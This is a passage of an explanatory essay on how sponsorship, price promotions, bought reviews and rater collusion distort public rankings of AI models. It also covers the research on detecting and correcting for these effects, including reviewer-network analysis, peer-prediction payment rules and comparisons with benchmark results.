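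When people do see a label, they tend to become more sceptical. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020) combined dozens of experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* and found that, on average, disclosure helped people recognise advertising and lowered their opinions of the brand and of the person or outlet promoting it. Similarly, the listeners who heard about Kim's gift card distrusted her advice about her phone company.

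Results from real platforms are more mixed. Ershov and colleagues cite some studies in which influencers lost trust or followers when they disclosed sponsorship, and others in which some influencers gained engagement. In *Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception*, Sahni and Nair (2020) varied how clearly a restaurant search app labelled its paid listings for more than 200,000 users. They found little evidence that weak labels tricked people into choosing the advertised restaurants. Users could look at a restaurant's menu and compare it with others before deciding. Viewers who hear that an AI model is safe have no equivalent way to check the claim, so a missing label probably does them more harm.

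Disclosure can make readers more sceptical without making their judgments more accurate. A reader who learns that a creator received credits still doesn't know how much, if at all, the credits inflated the creator's opinion. If she ignores every labelled post, she also discards the sincere ones, and creators who hide their sponsors gain an advantage over those who disclose them.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

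Disclosure can change what the adviser says. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants guessed the value of a jar of coins that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely gave them estimates. The guessers earned more for accurate answers, but some advisers earned more if the guess was high.

When the guessers learned about this conflict of interest, they discounted the advice, but the advisers also exaggerated more. The discount was too small to offset the extra exaggeration, so the guessers were less accurate than without the disclosure, and the advisers earned more.

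In a hypothetical example, an adviser with a secret interest overstates a value by $4 and the listener subtracts $3, leaving a guess that is $1 too high. After disclosing the interest, the adviser overstates the value by $8. The listener is now more suspicious and subtracts $5, but the guess is $3 too high.

Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers may feel that exaggerating is acceptable once the listener has been warned, or they may expect the listener to discount their advice and raise their figure to compensate. The same researchers found similar effects in further experiments, published in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). A creator who opens a video with the words "paid partnership" could feel just as free to overpraise the product.

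Later work suggests the problem has limits. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers avoid a conflict of interest, and more of them did so when they would otherwise have had to disclose it. Disclosure rules may therefore help by leading some creators to turn down sponsors. Experiments in which the conflict is unavoidable cannot show this benefit. Creators also want to keep their audience, whereas the advisers in the coin jar experiment had no reputation to lose.

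The setting also affects how listeners respond to a disclosure. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing might look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private, as someone watching a sponsored video can. A friend who admits to earning credits from a referral link and then waits for an answer makes it more awkward to refuse.

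### Why labels cannot repair an average

Even perfect labels on individual posts leave community signals distorted, because most people see only the total. Suppose a coding tool has 150 ordinary reviews averaging 4.0 stars, and its maker gives free credits to 50 more reviewers, whose ratings average 4.8. All 50 disclose the credits. The tool's overall rating is now:

(150 × 4.0 + 50 × 4.8) ÷ 200 = 4.2

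Readers can allow for the credits when they read the reviews one by one, but not when they see only "4.2 stars" in a list of tools, because they cannot tell how many reviewers received credits or what ratings those reviewers gave. A list sorted by rating would also place the tool above an equally good rival with 4.1 stars, so some people would never see the rival.

The FTC's Guides warn that a seller may deceive people if rewarded reviews materially raise an average star rating, even when those reviews are labelled, and that the seller would probably need to add a disclosure beside the average. But readers cannot tell from a note that "some reviewers received free credits" whether to subtract a tenth of a star or a whole one. They would need the average without the rewarded reviews, or the number of those reviews and their average rating.

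Votes and usage figures often have no place for a disclosure label. A blind vote is a single click, and a token processed at half price counts the same in a weekly total as one bought at full price.

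## Detecting and correcting for incentives

A vote or a token can't carry a label, so to rank models accurately, a site has to estimate an incentive's effect from its own data and remove that effect. The method depends on which signal the ranking uses.

### Adjusting usage for price

The simplest correction is to mark the days when a model was on promotion. The site needs a daily record of what customers actually paid. From this it calculates a regular price, such as the median over the previous 60 days, and marks any day when customers paid much less. The site keeps the mark if the price later returns to its old level, but removes it if the price stays low, because the model has then become cheaper. Unless the maker announces an end date, nobody can be sure during the offer whether the price cut is temporary.

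Promotions are hard to identify from price records. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) tracked the list prices of 421 paid models from 22 August to 19 November 2026 and counted 732 changes, a quarter of them by 50% or more. About four in ten changes returned a model to an earlier price. But 97% of the changes were to models with downloadable weights, which several hosts can sell at different prices, so some may reflect a change of host rather than a promotion. A site should therefore compare prices host by host. Free versions are easier to account for because OpenRouter ranks them separately. In one of its tables, the free version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash came fourth with 12.6 trillion tokens, and a reader could leave it out.

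Marking models that are on offer warns readers but doesn't show where those models would have ranked without the offer. Ranking by spending instead of token count gives less weight to cheap tokens. The two measures can differ widely. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that paid tokens rose 44-fold between early January and mid-November, while spending rose only 7.6-fold.

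Outsiders have to guess some inputs. The website *Who's winning the AI race?* estimates revenue by assuming that models' answers make up 1.5% of tokens and users' prompts the rest. If a model charges five times as much for answers as for prompts, and answers are 5% of its tokens, this assumption understates its revenue by about 12%. The site can also adjust for finished promotions by using the level of use afterwards as a baseline. That would have worked badly for GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, whose combined use rose when their discount ended.

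Another option is to count only users who paid full price. This excludes people on free credits, but the count falls to zero during a discount open to everyone, so the site has to wait until the offer ends.

To measure retention, the site identifies customers who first used the model during the promotion, waits for the old price to return, and counts how many still use the model some weeks later. Because every model loses some customers, the site compares this group with customers who joined at full price, after the same length of time. The test is impossible if the old price never returns, as with GPT-5.6.

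In an invented example, models A and B cost $1 per million tokens and model C costs $8. For one week, A's maker gives new customers 90% off, while B and C offer no discount. The new customers use 500 billion tokens, and A's existing customers use another 100 billion at full price.

| Measure | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 600 billion | 300 billion | 50 billion | A, B, C |
| Spending | $150,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 | C, B, A |
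| Users paying full price | 5,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | B, A, C |
| New customers still active eight weeks after the offer | 10% | 45% | 40% | B, C, A |

A comes last on retention, but the offer may still have won it many customers. If 20,000 people took the offer, 2,000 are now paying full price, which brings A's full-price total to 7,000 if its existing customers stay. For someone choosing a model, the number of full-price users some weeks after an offer is probably the best of these measures, because it includes the customers the promotion won and leaves out those who came only for the discount.

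Checking how accurate these corrections are requires knowing how much people would have used each model at full price. A platform could measure this by withholding a discount from a random tenth of its accounts. If accounts with the discount used five times as many tokens on average as those without it, the discount would account for four fifths of the discounted accounts' use.

### Finding products that buy reviews

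Amazon sellers who buy reviews recruit from a much smaller pool than the site's millions of customers, so their products tend to have reviewers in common. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) used this overlap to identify the products. It reused a sample of about 1,500 products whose sellers had recruited reviewers on Facebook, and added 2,714 competing products for comparison.

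The method links two products if the same person has reviewed both. It then measures how many reviewers each product shares with others, how central it is in the network, and how tightly its neighbours are linked:

clustering coefficient = linked pairs among a product's neighbours ÷ all pairs among its neighbours

If a product shares reviewers with four others, those four form six pairs. If five of those pairs also share reviewers, the product's clustering coefficient is 5/6, or about 0.83. The researchers trained a program on several kinds of information about 80% of the products and tested it on the rest.

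| Information used | Review buyers caught | Comparison products flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 80% | 16% |
| Ratings, timing and similar data | 75% | 14% |
| Wording | 56% | 7% |
| Images | 34% | 21% |
| All of these | 83% | 12% |

Checking for shared reviewers caught far more review buyers than checking wording did, but it also produced more than twice as many false alarms. In a fairer comparison, where the program has to pick the more suspicious of one review buyer and one comparison product, it would choose correctly 89% of the time using shared reviewers and 86% using wording. The bigger advantage of checking for shared reviewers is that it is harder to evade, because a seller can easily reword a review but has to find new people to avoid sharing reviewers. Some of the false alarms may also have been correct, since a comparison product's seller could have bought reviews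 without the researchers noticing.

He et al. also tried the method without known examples of cheating, on about 65,000 home and kitchen products. They sorted the products into 20 groups. Two of these groups contained 3.4% of all the products but about 70% of those that their trained program classified as review buyers. This result is encouraging but partly circular, because both the sorting and the program used data on which products shared reviewers.

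*Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* describes a newer method that identified 92.2% of the recruited reviewers whom the researchers had observed independently. Of the 100 bursts of reviews it ranked most suspicious, 87 belonged to products in known recruiting campaigns. The top 100 are the clearest cases, so accuracy is probably lower further down the list.

The same approach can work for AI products wherever accounts review or star many of them, and StarScout used a similar pattern to find fake GitHub stars. But AI enthusiasts often try every new tool, which would link honest products too, and a program trained on kitchen goods might mistake those enthusiasts for paid recruits. A campaign would also leave no shared reviewers if it used each fake account only once, which is easy to do on a forum.

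### What AI does to methods based on wording

The Amazon reviews are from 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT, so the figures for wording are probably out of date. Honest customers and cheats both use language models now, so a program that looks for AI-like text will flag some honest reviews and miss fakes written to sound casual.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers. Only 44 had suspected that AI wrote some of the answers, and they would have missed any that were well disguised. Of those 44, 64% relied on an AI-like style and 32% on close similarity between different workers' answers. More than half of the 44 discarded the suspect answers, which could also have removed answers from honest people who write formally.

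Similarity between accounts, such as ten of them making the same points in the same order, seems a better sign of paid promotion than polished prose, which is unremarkable on its own. Neither sign helps with blind votes, which contain no text.

### Paying for honest judgments

A site that pays people to compare models can't grade their answers, because a preference has no correct answer. Paying them for agreeing with each other would encourage them to guess the majority view. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposes a better rule, called peer prediction. The site uses one rater's report to predict another's, and pays the first rater according to how accurate the prediction is.

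Their example, adapted here to AI models, has two raters. Half of all models are strong and half are weak. Users have a good experience with a strong model 85% of the time and with a weak one 45% of the time. If one rater has a good experience, the other has a 71% chance of having one too. If the first has a poor experience, that chance is still 54%. A rater paid only for agreement would therefore say "good" even after a poor experience.

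Under peer prediction, the payment could be:

payment in cents = 150 + 100 × ln(predicted probability of the other rater's actual report)

| First rater's report | Other rater says "good" | Other rater says "poor" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 116 cents | 26 cents |
| "Poor" | 88 cents | 73 cents |

If the other rater is honest, a rater who had a poor experience can expect about 81 cents for saying so and 74 cents for lying. A rater who had a good experience can expect 90 cents for being honest and 83 cents for lying. On average, an honest rater earns 87 cents.

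The scheme fails if the raters agree in advance to say "good" every time. Each then earns 116 cents without trying the model. Neither has a reason to break the agreement, because saying "poor" while the other says "good" would earn only 88 cents.

Miller and colleagues suggest matching raters at random only after they have reported, so that they don't know whom to collude with. With three or more raters, the site can also fund each person's reward from the others' payments, which stops the group as a whole from gaining. A smaller group might still profit at the others' expense. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) points out that no payment rule can ensure honesty if all the raters can collude and pay one another.

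Larger rewards can in theory outweigh a bribe. In the example, a rater who had a poor experience earns only 7 cents more by being honest than by lying. To outweigh a $5 bribe for saying "good", the site would have to make the differences between payments more than 70 times as large. Even if the lowest payment were zero, the site would then pay over $40 on average for an honest rating.

Peer prediction also requires the site to know how common good experiences are and how raters interpret them. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, avoids this by asking each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. The score for an answer is:

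score = ln(actual share giving the answer ÷ average predicted share)

One scoring rule rewards people for choosing an answer that proves more common than predicted. The score is the natural logarithm of the answer's actual share divided by the geometric mean of the shares people predicted, and people earn separate points for accurate predictions. If 40% prefer model B when people had predicted 25%, choosing B scores 0.47 and choosing A scores −0.22, even though most people preferred A. The rule works because people tend to think their own opinion is more common than others expect it to be. Someone who prefers B should therefore expect B's share to exceed the average prediction.

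A secret voting group can exploit this. Suppose that 30% of honest raters prefer B, and everyone predicts that B will get 30% of the votes. If 20 of 100 raters secretly agree to choose B, their votes plus 24 from the 80 honest raters give B 44%. Choosing B then scores 0.38, while the honest majority who chose A score −0.22. The rule rewards the group because the other raters didn't predict its votes.

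### How the payment rules work in practice

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues tested a form of peer prediction in an online game. Each player secretly received one of two kinds of candy and reported which kind it was. In one version, groups of three played 20 rounds. Honest play earned an average of $0.91 per round, but each player earned $1.50 if all three always reported the better-paid candy. The share of games in which all three did this rose from 8% to about 46%, and only about 5% of games ended with everyone honest. In a separate group of players who received a flat $0.90 per round, two thirds told the truth throughout.

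Paying less for collusion than for honesty didn't make players honest. In another version of the experiment, players earned $0.15 for unanimous reports and $0.50 for honest play. Fewer than 2% of games settled on unanimous reports, but none settled on truthful ones. The experiment may have been a harder test of peer prediction than a real ranking would be, because players met the same people repeatedly and telling the truth took no effort. Comparing two long answers does take effort, and flat pay gives raters no incentive to do it carefully.

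Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 such rules and concluded that the evidence is too weak to recommend using them yet. Most are also too complicated for people to understand how their answers affect their pay.

Simply telling people that honest answers will earn them the most works better. In one experiment Lehmann describes, people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real but said they would give 77% when it was hypothetical. Those told that honest answers would pay best said 47%. But the promise may be false, and people who discover this may stop trusting the site.

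Later payment rules try to stop raters from earning money by always giving the same answer. One pays raters for agreeing on the same question but subtracts how often they agree across different questions, so two people who always say "good" earn nothing. Raters could still coordinate on something irrelevant, such as always choosing the longer answer, and *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) acknowledges that this may pay better than honesty.

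Raters can collude without meaning to if they all ask the same chatbot which answer is better. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a way to detect this in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. They collect AI answers to the same questions and look for agreement between raters that those answers don't explain. The method identified low-effort cheating in real datasets. It will probably work less well if raters use a chatbot whose answers differ from the ones collected.

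For now, a site that pays for comparisons would do better with modest flat pay and regular checks. It can include questions with known answers, such as a sum or a program that either runs or fails. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares expert checks of raters with tests of their consistency. Repeating a question would catch many careless raters, but not a partisan who recognises the same model both times.

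### Comparing crowd ranks with other tests

Votes, stars and discounts don't affect the results of a test with fixed questions and known answers. If a model ranks much higher with the crowd than on several such tests, the difference should be investigated. Investigators can find these models by estimating how crowd scores usually relate to test results, then looking for models whose crowd scores are far above the estimate.

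In a hypothetical ranking of 30 models, the gaps between actual and estimated scores have a standard deviation of 25 points. One model scores 60 points above its estimate. If the gaps follow a bell curve, there is about a 22% chance that at least one of the 30 will score that far above its estimate by luck alone.

A gap between crowd rankings and test scores doesn't prove manipulation, even when it is too large to be chance, because the two measure different things. Voters may like a model's tone, which a mathematics test doesn't measure. The test score may also be wrong, for example if the maker trained the model on the questions. When crowd rankings are based on usage, price matters too. Codesota found in April 2026 that models with better benchmark ranks tended, if anything, to have smaller shares of tokens on OpenRouter. The best models can cost 10 to 30 times as much as others, so a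 gap between usage and test results is normal.

A gap that opens during a promotional campaign and closes afterwards is stronger evidence of distortion. The investigator can then check whether the votes came from new accounts, the tokens were free, or the maker had entered a specially tuned version.

### The cost of false accusations

A detection method can look accurate even when most of its accusations are wrong. In He and colleagues' data, more than a third of the products had bought reviews. Suppose that only 5% of AI tools have bought reviews and that the method works equally well on them. Among 1,000 tools, it would correctly flag about 40 of the 50 with bought reviews, but it would also flag about 153 of the other 950. Only about one accusation in five would be correct. If a second, independent sign of equal strength pointed to the same tool, the chance that its reviews were bought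 would rise to about 56%, which is still too low for a public accusation.

He and colleagues warn that if platforms ban flagged sellers, a seller might buy reviews for a competitor to get it banned. They recommend lowering suspected sellers in search results instead. That would hurt an innocent seller less, but a rival could still gain from framing one. Ignoring the suspicious reviews seems better as a first response, much as Product Hunt gives some votes no points. Bought reviews would then do nothing for a cheat and little harm to a framed seller. Platforms should ban a seller only after a person has examined the evidence and the seller has had a chance to reply.

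### What outsiders would need to check

OpenRouter lets anyone download and republish its ranking data. To check for the effects of promotions, outsiders would also need the dates of each offer and how many tokens were used for free, at a discount and at full price. Counts of active accounts, grouped by the price at which they joined, would let outsiders measure retention without seeing anyone's identity. Even these figures would be incomplete, because OpenRouter leaves out requests that customers keep private.

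To detect paid campaigns in reviews, stars and votes, outsiders need a code for each account that stays the same across products, the date of each action, and a record of what the site later deleted. Deleted reviews are often the best evidence of a campaign. But a list of everything one person has reviewed can reveal who they are, even without a name, so sites could publish totals and give the detailed records to approved researchers.

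Sites that pay for judgments should publish the payment rule, the number of people paid and the results from an unpaid comparison group. Publishing exact detection rules could help cheats evade them, so a site could instead publish how often its filter wrongly flags votes or reviews known to be honest. It could also let an outside auditor test the filter on examples the site has not seen.
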